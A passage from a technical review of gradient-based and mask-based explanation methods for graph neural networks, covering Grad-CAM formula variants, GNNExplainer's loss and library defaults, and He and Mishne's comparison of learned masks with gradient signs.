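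Here $x'$ is the baseline, often all zeros. In the nitro example, the path raises $n_1$ and $n_2$ together from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 1 until the groups are half present and 0 after that, so each group gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the molecule and the output at the baseline. The method's main attraction is that its scores add up to this difference in general.

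An all-zero baseline represents an atom of no element or a word with no meaning, and a GNN may produce strange output for such inputs. Edges have a more natural baseline, a weight of zero, which leaves the atoms in place without bonds. With that baseline, *Explaining GNN Model Predictions using Captum*, a tutorial that works through the Mutagenicity dataset, simplifies the formula to the average of $\partial z_c/\partial e_{uv}$ as all the edge weights rise together from 0 to 1. The edge scores then add up to the difference in $z_c$ with and without the bonds, so they leave out any part of the prediction that comes from the atoms alone.

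The tutorial states that integrated gradients tends to give more accurate explanations than saliency. Its evidence is weak, consisting of pictures of one randomly chosen mutagenic molecule, judged by whether the nitro group stands out. The integration path also passes through graphs with partially weighted bonds, which raises the same "introduced evidence" problem as soft masks.

Gradients can also miss evidence without saturation. If a network takes the maximum over a node's neighbours, only the neighbour that supplies the maximum receives a gradient. Baldassarre and Azizpour tested saliency on a graph in which a person had two sick neighbours. Saliency highlighted only one of them when the network took the maximum, but both when it took the sum. Integrated gradients may not help, because the same neighbour can supply the maximum all along the path.

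### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the vectors inside the network rather than the input features. It is based on class activation mapping (CAM), a method for image classifiers. Pope and colleagues adapted both methods to graphs.

CAM applies to a network that averages its last-layer node vectors and passes the result to a linear classifier. Let $h_{v,k}$ be entry $k$ (channel $k$) of node $v$'s vector in the last layer, $N$ the number of nodes, and $w_k^c$ the classifier's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

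$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_v h_{v,k}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \left(\sum_k w_k^c\, h_{v,k}\right)$$

CAM relies on the rearrangement on the right, which writes the logit as the average of one number per node. Each node's number is therefore its exact share of the logit, up to the factor $1/N$. CAM applies the ReLU function to this number, replacing negative values with zero, and uses the result as the node's score.

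Many GNNs have several layers after the readout, and CAM then has no single weight per channel. Grad-CAM replaces the weight with a gradient averaged over the nodes:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{v,k}}, \qquad s_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\, h_{v,k}\right)$$

For the network that CAM requires, each derivative $\partial z_c/\partial h_{v,k}$ equals $w_k^c/N$ at every node, and so does the average over nodes. Each Grad-CAM score is therefore the CAM score divided by $N$. Pope and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, which is right for rankings and for scores rescaled within a graph, but raw Grad-CAM scores shrink as the molecule gets larger. If the readout sums over nodes instead of averaging, the factor $1/N$ disappears and the scores match exactly.

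The methods differ when the classifier isn't linear. Grad-CAM still produces node scores, but $\alpha_k^c$ is now only the local slope of the logit with respect to channel $k$, and the scores no longer add up to the logit. Saturation can also occur again, this time in the layers after the readout. If those layers are flat around the current graph vector, every $\alpha_k^c$ is close to zero.

### Two formulas with the same name

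Longa and colleagues write Grad-CAM without the average over nodes. In their version, each node uses its own gradient:

$$s_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{v,k}}\, h_{v,k}\right)$$

Some implementations of Grad-CAM compute gradient times input at a hidden layer and then apply ReLU. Two programs labelled Grad-CAM can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction.

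If a network sums or averages its last-layer node vectors, the gradient with respect to those vectors is the same at every node, whatever classifier follows, so averaging the gradients over nodes doesn't change them. Most comparisons on molecules and sentences apply Grad-CAM to the last layer of a network with one of these readouts, so versions of Grad-CAM with and without this averaging often give the same result.

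With a maximum readout, the averaged and per-node formulas can give very different scores. Suppose two nodes have values 5 and 4 in a single channel, and the logit rises one for one with the maximum. Only the node with 5 has a gradient, equal to 1. The averaged weight is therefore 0.5, so the averaged formula gives scores of 2.5 and 2, while the per-node formula gives 5 and 0. The per-node scores are more faithful to how the network computed this output. The averaged scores also give credit to the second node, which carries nearly the same signal and would matter if someone deleted the first. The formulas also give different scores when the readout weights nodes differently or when Grad-CAM is applied to any earlier layer.

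In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) used the averaged formula on graphs of cells from breast tissue and also adapted a variant, Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ weights each node's gradient using second and third derivatives before averaging. A paper that reports results for "Grad-CAM" should state which formula and layer it used.

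### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last layer because its node vectors are closest to the prediction. These vectors also contain the most information from other nodes, because they have gone through the most rounds of message passing. In nitrobenzene, the vectors of six of the nine atoms may contain information from an oxygen after three layers, and all nine may after five, the number in the Captum tutorial's network. A ring carbon may therefore get a high Grad-CAM score because of the nitro group.

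Yuan and colleagues make the same point more generally. They note that Grad-CAM assumes a node's final vector reflects its importance in the input, a heuristic that may be false. Graph-SST2 gives two reasons to doubt this assumption, because BERT mixes information between words and the GNN then mixes it again.

Using an earlier layer reduces the blurring but makes the average over nodes harder to justify. A channel can raise the class score at one node and lower it at another, depending on the surrounding nodes, and the average cancels these effects. In the extreme case, applying the averaged formula to one-hot input features gives each chemical element a single weight $\alpha_k^c$, so every carbon in the molecule gets the same score regardless of its position. The per-node formula avoids this problem at the input, where it becomes gradient times input with negative scores removed.

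Pope and colleagues also define a version of Grad-CAM that averages the scores from all layers, and Jaume and colleagues adopt it to get smoother scores. Neither formula rescales each layer's scores before averaging, so a layer with large scores can dominate the result.

### Negative evidence and empty explanations

ReLU sets every negative node score to zero. If a network treats a sulfonic acid group as evidence against mutagenicity, an explanation for the class "mutagenic" gives the group's atoms a score of zero, the same as atoms that had no effect. Computing a second map for the other class may recover this evidence, since an atom that lowers one logit often raises the other. This isn't guaranteed, because the two logits have separate weights.

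ReLU sometimes sets every Grad-CAM score to zero. *GradCam*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, describes an image classifier whose map was entirely zero. The suggested cause is that most gradients for the target class were negative, possibly because the output had saturated. In a GNN with two logits, the same result can occur more simply, because a class can have a high probability even when its logit is negative. For example, logits of −1 and −3 give the first class a probability of 0.88. With an average readout and a linear classifier without a bias, the Grad-CAM scores for that class before ReLU must add up to −1, so all of them may be negative. If they are, Grad-CAM returns an empty explanation for a confident prediction.

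Explaining the difference $z_c - z_o$ between the two logits avoids this failure, since that difference determines the probability. Dropping ReLU also avoids it and keeps the negative evidence. How a comparison handles empty maps can also affect its results. Longa and colleagues discard any mask whose largest and smallest values differ by less than 0.001, which would remove a graph with an empty map from Grad-CAM's results instead of counting it as a failure.

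### Why the standard form fails for node classification

Some GNNs label individual nodes, such as papers in a citation network. Yuan and colleagues state that neither CAM nor Grad-CAM can explain these models. This is because the prediction for node $v$ depends on the last layer only through $v$'s own vector, so the gradient at every other node in that layer is zero.

The averaged formula turns $v$'s gradient into channel weights and applies them to the whole graph. A node then scores highly if its vector resembles that of a typical class member, even if it is too far from $v$ to have influenced the prediction. The per-node formula instead gives a score only to $v$ itself. Longa and colleagues list Grad-CAM as applicable to node classification, and their formula can be computed, but at the last layer it can't show which neighbours mattered. At an earlier layer, some neighbours would have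 a non-zero gradient.

MUTAG and Graph-SST2 are graph classification tasks, so this limitation doesn't affect them directly, but it restricts what one can conclude from studies that include both kinds of task.

### Turning node scores into edge scores

In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) gave each edge the sum of its two endpoints' scores. For saliency, they scored each endpoint by taking the gradient with respect to the message vector it sends out and summing the gradient's signed entries. For Grad-CAM, they used the averaged channel weights without ReLU.

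Such a score describes the atoms at either end of a bond, not the bond itself. A bond between two important atoms scores highly even if the network would make the same prediction without it. The gradient with respect to an atom's outgoing vector also combines the atom's effects through all its bonds. A derivative with respect to each edge's weight separates these effects and is a better choice for saliency wherever the software allows it.

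Longa and colleagues convert edge scores to node scores by averaging the scores of each node's edges. Adding them up would favour atoms with many bonds, and taking the largest would give an atom full credit for a single important bond. No combination of rules for converting node scores to edge scores and back always recovers the original scores. For example, if a chain of three nodes has scores 1, 0 and 0, adding the scores of each edge's endpoints gives edge scores of 1 and 0. Averaging these back gives node scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the conversion alone raises the middle node's score by 0.5.

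Kasanishi and colleagues tested the converted scores on three kinds of task. The first used BA-shapes, an artificial graph with five-node "house" patterns attached, where a GCN labels nodes by their place in a house. The measure was the share of the house's edges among the five highest-scoring ones. For the second, a gated GNN classified small molecules from the QM9 dataset as aromatic or not, and the explanation had to find the bonds of the ring. The third removed the five top-scoring edges one by one from networks such as Cora, a citation graph, and measured how far the output fell. Higher is better in every column:

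| | House edges found | Ring bonds found | Fall in output, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 |
| Saliency | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Removing each edge in turn | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

LIME reduces the weights of random sets of edges and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Kasanishi and colleagues conclude that LIME is the best of these methods for real data, and suggest that changing several edges at once helps it.

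Grad-CAM barely beat random scores on BA-shapes and Cora, where the GCN classified nodes, but found 88% of the ring bonds when the network classified whole molecules. One would expect this difference between tasks from the formula. The ring test also suits endpoint scores unusually well, because a ring bond has ring atoms at both ends, while a bond that leaves the ring has a ring atom at only one end. A network that relied on a particular bond between otherwise unimportant atoms would be a harder test.

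The removal test favours two of the methods by design. One removes each edge in turn and ranks the edges by the fall in output, which is also what the test measures. The other, LIME, estimates nearly the same thing. Saliency came fairly close on Cora with much less computation. GNNExplainer scored 0.44 on the ring test, only slightly above the 0.36 for random scores, but this result comes from one model on one dataset, and Kasanishi and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

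### Cost and software

Saliency and Grad-CAM each need one forward pass and one backward pass per graph and class, though Grad-CAM's backward pass can stop at the chosen layer. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step, and the default is 50 steps in Captum, the PyTorch explanation library that PyG uses for gradient methods. Removing edges one at a time takes one forward pass per edge. Kasanishi and colleagues report that one explanation on a graph of Amazon purchases took 705 seconds on average with edge removal and 79 seconds with LIME.

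PyG gives access to Captum through a class called CaptumExplainer. PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer* lists six supported methods, including saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. Several details affect the scores:

- Node masks always have one score per feature, so the user has to choose how to reduce them to one per node.
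- Captum's saliency returns absolute values unless the user passes `abs=False`.
- For a model in PyG's binary classification mode, the explainer accepts only probabilities, so gradients become tiny when the model is confident. A model with two outputs can return logits if the user declares it as multiclass.
- PyG makes integrated gradients process one step at a time, which makes it slower than the same method in Captum alone.

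The Captum tutorial is a good starting point for computing edge scores, but its network returns log-probabilities rather than logits. Also, label 0 means "mutagenic" in Mutagenicity, so a user who assumes that 1 does will explain the wrong class. The tutorial merges the two directions of a bond by adding the absolute values of their scores, so opposite signs never cancel.

Captum's documentation describes its Grad-CAM as designed for convolutional networks. The code treats the first dimension of a layer's output as separate examples and the second as channels. In a GNN layer, the first dimension holds nodes, so Captum treats each node as a separate image and doesn't average over nodes, which gives the per-node formula. Captum also makes ReLU optional. DIG, a library for deep learning on graphs, has a Grad-CAM class written for GNNs, with a setting for graph or node classification.

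For graph classification, it is easy enough to write Grad-CAM directly. In the code below, `encode` stands for the message-passing layers and `classify` for the readout and classifier, and the input is a single graph:

```python
h = model.encode(x, edge_index)        # one row per node
z = model.classify(h).squeeze()[c]     # logit of class c
g = torch.autograd.grad(z, h)[0]       # gradient, same shape as h

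averaged = (h @ g.mean(dim=0)).relu()  # Pope and colleagues
per_node = (h * g).sum(dim=1).relu()   # Longa and colleagues
```

The model should be in evaluation mode, because dropout would otherwise change the scores from run to run. With a sum or average readout, the last two lines should agree up to rounding error, so comparing them is a quick way to check that the code takes gradients at the right layer.

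## Running GNNExplainer, and how it relates to gradients

Saliency and Grad-CAM compute derivatives at the original graph and turn them directly into scores. GNNExplainer also uses derivatives, but to search for a small subgraph on which the network still makes the same prediction.

### From mutual information to a likely prediction

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises

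$$MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

$Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the network's probabilities are. With two classes, the entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and about 0.69 when both have 0.5. $H(Y)$, the entropy on the full graph, doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph, so maximising the expression means finding the subgraph on which the network is most certain.

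"Mutual information" is a loose name for this difference, which can be negative, unlike true mutual information. For example, if the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.98 on the full molecule and 0.7 on a subgraph, the difference is about −0.51.

The network can also be certain of a different class from the one it originally predicted. Suppose it labels a molecule mutagenic, and the probability of "mutagenic" is 0.90 on subgraph A and 0.05 on subgraph B. The entropy is about 0.33 for A and 0.20 for B, so minimising entropy favours B, even though the network predicts the opposite class on it. Minimising entropy alone therefore doesn't ensure that the chosen subgraph maximises the probability of the original prediction, although Ying and colleagues write that it does.

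The loss that GNNExplainer minimises in practice avoids this problem. To explain why the model predicts a particular class $c$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of that class on the reduced graph. The cross-entropy is 0.11 for A and 3.00 for B, so A has the lower loss. GNNExplainer therefore looks for a subgraph that makes the chosen class likely. The probability may even rise above its value on the full graph, because the search can delete evidence against the class.

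### From subgraphs to a soft mask

Trying every subgraph to find the best one is practical only for small molecules. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds and therefore 512 possible sets of bonds, while a molecule with 31 bonds, about the average in Mutagenicity, has over two billion.

Ying and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the edge belongs to the subgraph. They treat these probabilities as independent, a simplification known as a mean-field approximation. Independent probabilities can't express a choice such as "one of these two nitro groups, but not both".

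The loss should now be an average over all the subgraphs that one could draw with these probabilities. Computing it would require many runs of the network, so Ying and colleagues run the network once on the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability. They justify this step with Jensen's inequality, which states that for a convex function $f$,

$$f(\mathbb{E}[G_S]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(G_S)]$$

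This argument has two problems. First, GNNs aren't convex, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Second, they call the loss on the average graph an upper bound on the average loss, but under convexity it is a lower bound, so making it small wouldn't guarantee a small average loss. Their real justification is empirical, since they found that the method often reaches good explanations anyway.

The two quantities differ for the saturated network from the previous section, whose score was $\min(1, n_1+n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ mark the presence of two nitro groups. If both groups have a weight of 0.5, the score on the average graph is 1. But if each group is instead kept independently with probability 0.5, a quarter of the sampled subgraphs contain neither group and score 0, so the average score is 0.75. A soft mask can therefore preserve a prediction that many of the corresponding subgraphs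 would not.

To keep the weights between 0 and 1 during the search, GNNExplainer gives each edge an unrestricted parameter $M_e$ and passes it through a sigmoid:

$$m_e = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M_e}}$$

A parameter of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, parameters of 1 and −1 give 0.73 and 0.27, and parameters of 3 and −3 give 0.95 and 0.05. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters while the network's own weights stay fixed.

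### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can learn a feature mask at the same time as the edge mask. In the original version, one feature mask $F$ applies to every node in the explanation, so for one-hot atom features it ranks chemical elements across the whole molecule rather than individual atoms.

Setting a feature to zero is a poor test of its importance if zero is itself informative. Suppose an atom's charge is a feature, and the network relies on the charge being 0. Multiplying 0 by any mask value leaves it unchanged, so the feature appears irrelevant. Ying and colleagues deal with this by replacing masked features with values that occur elsewhere in the data:

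$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

$Z$ is a random draw from the observed feature values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Features keep their real values where $F$ is 1 and take their values from $Z$ where $F$ is 0.

PyTorch Geometric (PyG) leaves this step out. PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* multiplies the features by the mask, so a feature with value 0 can't receive credit, just as with gradient times input. PyG also adds the option of a mask with one weight per node, which scales all of that node's features together. This mask gives node scores directly, so GNNExplainer can be compared with Grad-CAM without converting edge scores.

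### The loss as implemented

Preserving the prediction isn't enough to produce a small explanation, since the full graph preserves it perfectly. Ying and colleagues first impose a limit on the size of the subgraph, but the programs replace this limit with penalties. With the default weights, PyG minimises

$$L = -\log p_c + 0.005\sum_{e} m_e + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} h(m_e) + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j} f_j + \frac{0.1}{|F|}\sum_{j} h(f_j)$$

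where $m_e$ are the edge weights, $f_j$ the feature weights, $|E|$ and $|F|$ their numbers, and

$$h(m) = -m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

The sums of $m_e$ and $f_j$ penalise large explanations. The function $h$ is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the entropy terms push weights towards 0 or 1. If the user requests only an edge mask, the last two terms disappear.

The defaults differ between programs, and from the original paper:

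| | PyG | DIG | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (epochs) | 100 | 100 | 100 to 300 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Edge size | 0.005 × sum | 0.001 × sum | 0.005 |
| Edge entropy | 1.0 × mean | 0.001 × mean | not given |
| Feature size | 1.0 × mean | 1.0 × sum | 0.1 |
| Feature entropy | 0.1 × mean | 0.1 × mean | not given |
| Graph Laplacian | none | none | 0.5 |

A graph Laplacian penalty discourages differences between neighbouring nodes. In DIG, the feature mask is off by default, and turning it on is not recommended. The `forward` function accepts an option to turn the mask on, but doesn't pass the option to the optimiser, so the setting has no effect.

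These still appear to be PyG's current settings, since the release notes for version 2.8 (2026) list no change to GNNExplainer. The documentation page, *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer*, states that the size penalty multiplies the number of nodes in the explanation, but the code adds up edge weights. In molecules, each bond incurs the penalty twice because it appears as two directed edges.

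Anyone who reuses old results should also check the PyG version. Until May 2025, all GNNExplainer objects in a program shared one set of penalty weights, a bug that jeffguy (2025) found and fixed. Creating an explainer with a new weight changed that weight for every existing explainer, and for later ones created with default settings. A script that created several explainers with different penalties before running any of them would have used the last weights for all of them.

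### How the penalties compete with the prediction

For two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to an edge's weight is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial m_e} = -(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial(z_c - z_o)}{\partial m_e}$$

where $z_o$ is the other class's logit. Ignoring the entropy term, an edge's weight rises only if $(1-p_c)$ times the derivative of the logit difference exceeds 0.005. With $p_c$ at 0.98 the derivative must exceed 0.25, and with $p_c$ at 0.999 it must exceed 5. GNNExplainer can therefore discard helpful edges as long as the network stays confident without them, which is what makes its explanations compact. It also means that the same penalty removes more from confident predictions than from uncertain ones.

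The entropy penalty has a less welcome effect, since it can raise the weights of edges that barely affect the prediction. In an appendix to their paper with Akbar Rafiey and Yusu Wang, He and Mishne show that this penalty has no average effect on the weights at first, because they start around 0.5, and then speeds up whatever movement the first step began. But individual weights start slightly above or below 0.5, since PyG draws each $M_e$ at random with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$ for a graph with $N$ nodes. The entropy term pushes a weight upwards with a strength of $M_e/|E|$, and the size term pushes it down with a strength of 0.005. If an edge barely affects the prediction, its weight will therefore drift upwards when $M_e$ starts above $0.005\,|E|$.

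For a molecule with 30 atoms and 62 directed edges, this threshold is 0.31, and about 12% of edges start above it. For a sentence of 20 words with 19 edges, the threshold is 0.095, and about 38% of edges start above it. PyG's default settings could therefore give high scores to many irrelevant edges on Graph-SST2. Under DIG's defaults, the threshold equals the number of edges, so no edge would start above it. Lowering PyG's entropy weight from 1.0 to 0.1 raises the two thresholds to 3.1 and 0.95, so edges would rarely start above them.

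### How far the mask moves

GNNExplainer usually runs with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If an edge's gradient stays steady, each step changes $M_e$ by roughly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore change $M_e$ by about 1. An edge that starts at a weight of 0.50 then finishes near 0.73 or 0.27, and can't get close to 1 or 0.

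An example in the documentation of DGL, another GNN library, shows this pattern. For one graph, the printed edge weights range from 0.17 to 0.83, which correspond to parameters of about −1.6 and 1.6. All seven feature weights lie between 0.24 and 0.30, or parameters between −1.2 and −0.9, as one would expect if every parameter had moved down by 1 from a random start near 0. The mask shows that the size penalty outweighed the evidence for every feature, but the differences between the seven weights may be little more than noise.

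Edge rankings have the same weakness. Suppose an irrelevant edge starts at 0.60 and drifts upwards, while an important edge starts at 0.50. After 100 steps, the irrelevant edge still ranks higher, at about 0.80 compared with 0.73. Real gradients change during the search, so the ranking isn't purely random, but the starting values can affect it.

Ying and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001. If they used exactly that rate, 300 steps would move a weight only from 0.50 to about 0.57. He and Mishne raised the rate to 0.5 in one experiment to make sure the search converged. PyG's tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses 200 steps. Recording the loss and running until it levels off is better than relying on a fixed number of steps.

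The following code does this for the edges of one graph, with a longer search and a weaker entropy penalty than the defaults:

```python
from torch_geometric.explain import Explainer, GNNExplainer

settings = dict(task_level='graph', return_type='raw',
                mode='multiclass_classification')
search = GNNExplainer(lr=0.05, epochs=500, edge_ent=0.1)
explainer = Explainer(model, search, explanation_type='model',
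                      edge_mask_type='object', model_config=settings)
scores = explainer(x, edge_index).edge_mask   # one per directed edge
```

`return_type='raw'` means the model returns logits. Running GNNExplainer for 500 steps takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes, whereas saliency takes one of each. The extra time is manageable for a few molecules but becomes substantial for thousands.

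Running the search for longer doesn't recover a full ranking of the edges. Once it converges, most of the edges it keeps have weights close to 1, so tiny differences decide which of them reach the top $k$.

### Thresholding and whole-graph labels

The search returns soft weights, so the last step is to choose a threshold. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size, which they set to 10 for real data, and they keep all edges tied at the threshold. DIG leaves out 70% of the edges by default. A fixed threshold of 0.5 is risky in PyG because weights start near 0.5, so it mostly separates weights that rose during the search from those that fell.

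When a GNN labels a single node, only edges that can carry messages to that node affect the output. Explanations therefore tend to be small connected subgraphs, and Ying and colleagues keep only the piece that contains the node. The optimisation is the same when the GNN labels a whole graph, but the readout collects vectors from every node, so two distant parts of a molecule can both affect the prediction and the explanation need not be connected.

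For chemistry, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece, because they expect a functional group to be connected. This gives tidier pictures but can discard real evidence. If a network labels a molecule mutagenic only because it has two nitro groups at opposite ends, the largest piece contains just one of them, and the picture no longer shows the reason for the prediction. The rule makes even less sense for sentences, where two words far apart in the parse may both carry sentiment.

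Edge masks have another limitation when the label applies to the whole graph, because they remove messages but not nodes. Even with every edge weight at zero, each atom's own vector still reaches the readout in most GNNs. A network that identifies mutagens mainly by counting oxygens could make the same prediction without any bonds, in which case the size penalty would push every edge weight down. The same could happen on Graph-SST2, where BERT's word vectors already contain context. Running the network once with all edges removed, before interpreting an edge mask, would reveal this problem. If the prediction hardly changes, a node mask is more appropriate.

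### The case against gradients

Ying and colleagues developed GNNExplainer partly because they considered gradients unsuitable for graphs. They cite saturation and evidence that saliency maps can mislead, and say both problems are worse for discrete inputs. An edge is either present or absent, but a gradient describes the effect of a small change in its weight. The gradient may be very large over a tiny range of weights and negligible everywhere else, so its value at a weight of 1 may be no guide to the effect of deleting the edge.

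For example, suppose a network's score depends on an edge's weight $\omega$ through a steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-100(\omega-0.5)})$. Deleting the edge lowers the score from about 1 to about 0, but the gradient is practically zero at $\omega=1$ and 25 at $\omega=0.5$. Saliency therefore misses this edge, while GNNExplainer, which starts near 0.5, would find it immediately.

But GNNExplainer follows gradients too. If the steep part lay at 0.9 instead, the gradient at the starting weight would be practically zero, and the size penalty would push the weight down even though the edge matters. GNNExplainer's advantage is that it takes gradients at many different weights. Integrated gradients does this too, and covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

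Ying and colleagues also argue that edges can matter jointly. An edge may be important only if another path exists that completes a ring with it, and adding up separate contributions can't describe this. GNNExplainer adjusts all the edges together, but it still outputs one number per edge, which can't show this dependence either.

Even with joint optimisation, GNNExplainer may leave out redundant evidence. In the saturated example with two nitro groups, a total weight of 1 across the two groups is enough to preserve the score, and the entropy penalty favours keeping one group and dropping the other. The random starting values may determine which one it keeps.

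### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

He and Mishne worked out what GNNExplainer converges to in simple cases. They start with a single-layer linear GNN that sums the messages from a node's neighbours and assigns the node to one of two classes. The node's logit is a sum with one term per neighbour, and each term equals the derivative of the logit with respect to the weight of the edge to that neighbour. The probability of the predicted class rises with this sum, so the best mask keeps every edge with a positive term and drops the rest.

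Suppose a node has four edges with contributions of 2.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.5. The logit is 0.7 and the probability 0.67. Keeping only the first two edges raises the logit to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91, and no other choice does better:

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Best mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mask keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it doesn't show that edge 1 contributes nearly seven times as much as edge 2, or that edge 4 is strong evidence against the prediction while edge 3 hardly matters. In this case, signed saliency is more informative and takes less computation.

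Their more general result applies to any network in the two-class setting, but only to one edge at a time. If the derivative of the logit with respect to an edge's weight is positive for every weight from 0 to 1, the best weight is 1 because the logit keeps rising, and if the derivative is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. With the size penalty, the best weight is 1 only if the derivative is also large enough to outweigh the penalty.

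This result requires the derivative to keep the same sign over the whole range, but saliency measures the derivative only at 1. The result also assumes the other edges stay fixed, whereas GNNExplainer changes all the edges at once.

### One weight for all layers

He and Mishne prove a related result, that gradients and edge deletion give identical scores in a linear GNN where each layer has its own edge weights. The output changes linearly with any one of these weights, so its derivative with respect to that weight equals the fall in output from deleting the edge in that layer alone.

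This no longer holds when all layers share a mask, as they do in PyG. In a three-layer network, a message can travel from node $u$ to $v$, back to $u$, and to $v$ again. It crosses the edge from $u$ to $v$ twice, so its contribution is proportional to $\omega^2$. The derivative of $\omega^2$ at 1 is 2, but deleting the edge lowers $\omega^2$ by only 1. The output of even a linear network can therefore be non-linear in a shared edge weight.

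To extend the result to ReLU networks, He and Mishne assume that every unit is active independently and with the same probability. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy this, but gradients and deletion gave very similar scores in every layer of a four-layer ReLU network they tested.

### Negative evidence in a learned mask

To test the theory, He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer with a rule they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is above a threshold, usually zero, and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two masks are proportional and 0 if no edge is non-zero in both.

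Their simplest task, Negative Evidence, uses graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear GNN perfectly predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. For a node with more red neighbours, GNNExplainer kept the edges to red nodes and scored the edges to blue and grey nodes near zero. GNNExplainer's average similarity with Positive Gradients was 0.998.

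That agreement is convincing, because most edges lead to grey nodes and a mask that kept every edge would have done badly. But He and Mishne chose conditions that suit the theory. They turned off the entropy penalty, reduced the size penalty to 0.001, and also used 0.001 as the threshold for Positive Gradients. With a threshold of zero, tiny positive gradients on grey edges would have counted as evidence.

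The masks also confirm that GNNExplainer has a practical weakness. It gives similar scores to blue neighbours, which are evidence against "more red", and grey neighbours, which are irrelevant. Grad-CAM with ReLU would do the same.

He and Mishne show that running GNNExplainer again with the other class as the target recovers the missing evidence. In their test, the second mask kept the blue edges, and subtracting it from the first gave scores with an average cosine similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients. This task can't be used to test whether subtraction also recovers the size of each contribution, because all red nodes have the same features and so contribute equally. According to the theory, it shouldn't, since each mask keeps only signs.

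One can do this in PyG by choosing the "phenomenon" setting and supplying the opposite label. DIG learns a mask for every class unless the user specifies a class. In both libraries, learning the second mask doubles the computation.

With a third colour, green, the agreement between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was again 0.998, but edges to the other colours no longer had negative raw gradients, because the network could learn evidence for each class separately. A single logit then doesn't reflect evidence for the other classes. This is another reason to take gradients of $z_c - z_o$ for two-class molecule networks with two logits. The same difference determines GNNExplainer's cross-entropy.

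### A harder artificial task

On Infection, a four-layer ReLU network predicted how many steps each node was from the nearest infected node in random graphs of 1,000 nodes. The network was again perfectly accurate, but GNNExplainer's average similarity with Positive Gradients fell to 0.85.

A cosine similarity of 0.85 is hard to interpret alone because masks have no negative entries, so even unrelated masks can have a high similarity. If half the edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge has a similarity of 0.71 with the rule, and a mask of uniformly random scores has about 0.61. If three-quarters are positive, these figures rise to 0.87 and 0.75. He and Mishne include both baselines, and the margin over them is more informative than the similarity.

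The settings may also have limited the agreement. He and Mishne report 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, which they call PyG's default, although PyG's default is 0.01. At 0.003, the parameters would move by only about 0.3, leaving weights that began at 0.50 near 0.57 or 0.43. Such a mask could match the sign of every gradient and still differ from a mask of ones and zeros. The result is compatible with the theory, but it doesn't strongly test what GNNExplainer would converge to.

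### Molecules and sentences

He and Mishne then repeated the comparison on eight real datasets, using GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers. Five of the datasets, including Cora, involve labelling nodes, and the other three (MUTAG, PROTEINS and Graph-SST2) involve labelling whole graphs. GNNExplainer's masks resembled Positive Gradients on these data too. For example, the similarity was 0.957 for one node in Cora with a two-layer GCN. They suggest that GNNExplainer's loss of the gradient's size may explain why plain edge gradients beat it in some benchmarks.

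They also checked whether the theorem's condition holds by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recording whether its gradient changed sign. For node classification, few gradients changed sign, though slightly more did as the networks became more non-linear. For graph classification, almost all did, so the condition fails for nearly every edge in the MUTAG and Graph-SST2 networks, and the theorem can't explain the similarity there.

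He and Mishne offer an explanation based on the direction of the changes. In most networks, more edges had a gradient that was negative near a weight of 0 and positive at 1 than the reverse. For such an edge, the logit falls and then rises as the weight increases from 0 to 1, so the best weight is at one end. If the lowest point is below the starting weight of about 0.5, gradient descent raises the weight to 1, as Positive Gradients predicts. If the lowest point is above the starting weight, the weight goes to 0 and the two methods disagree.

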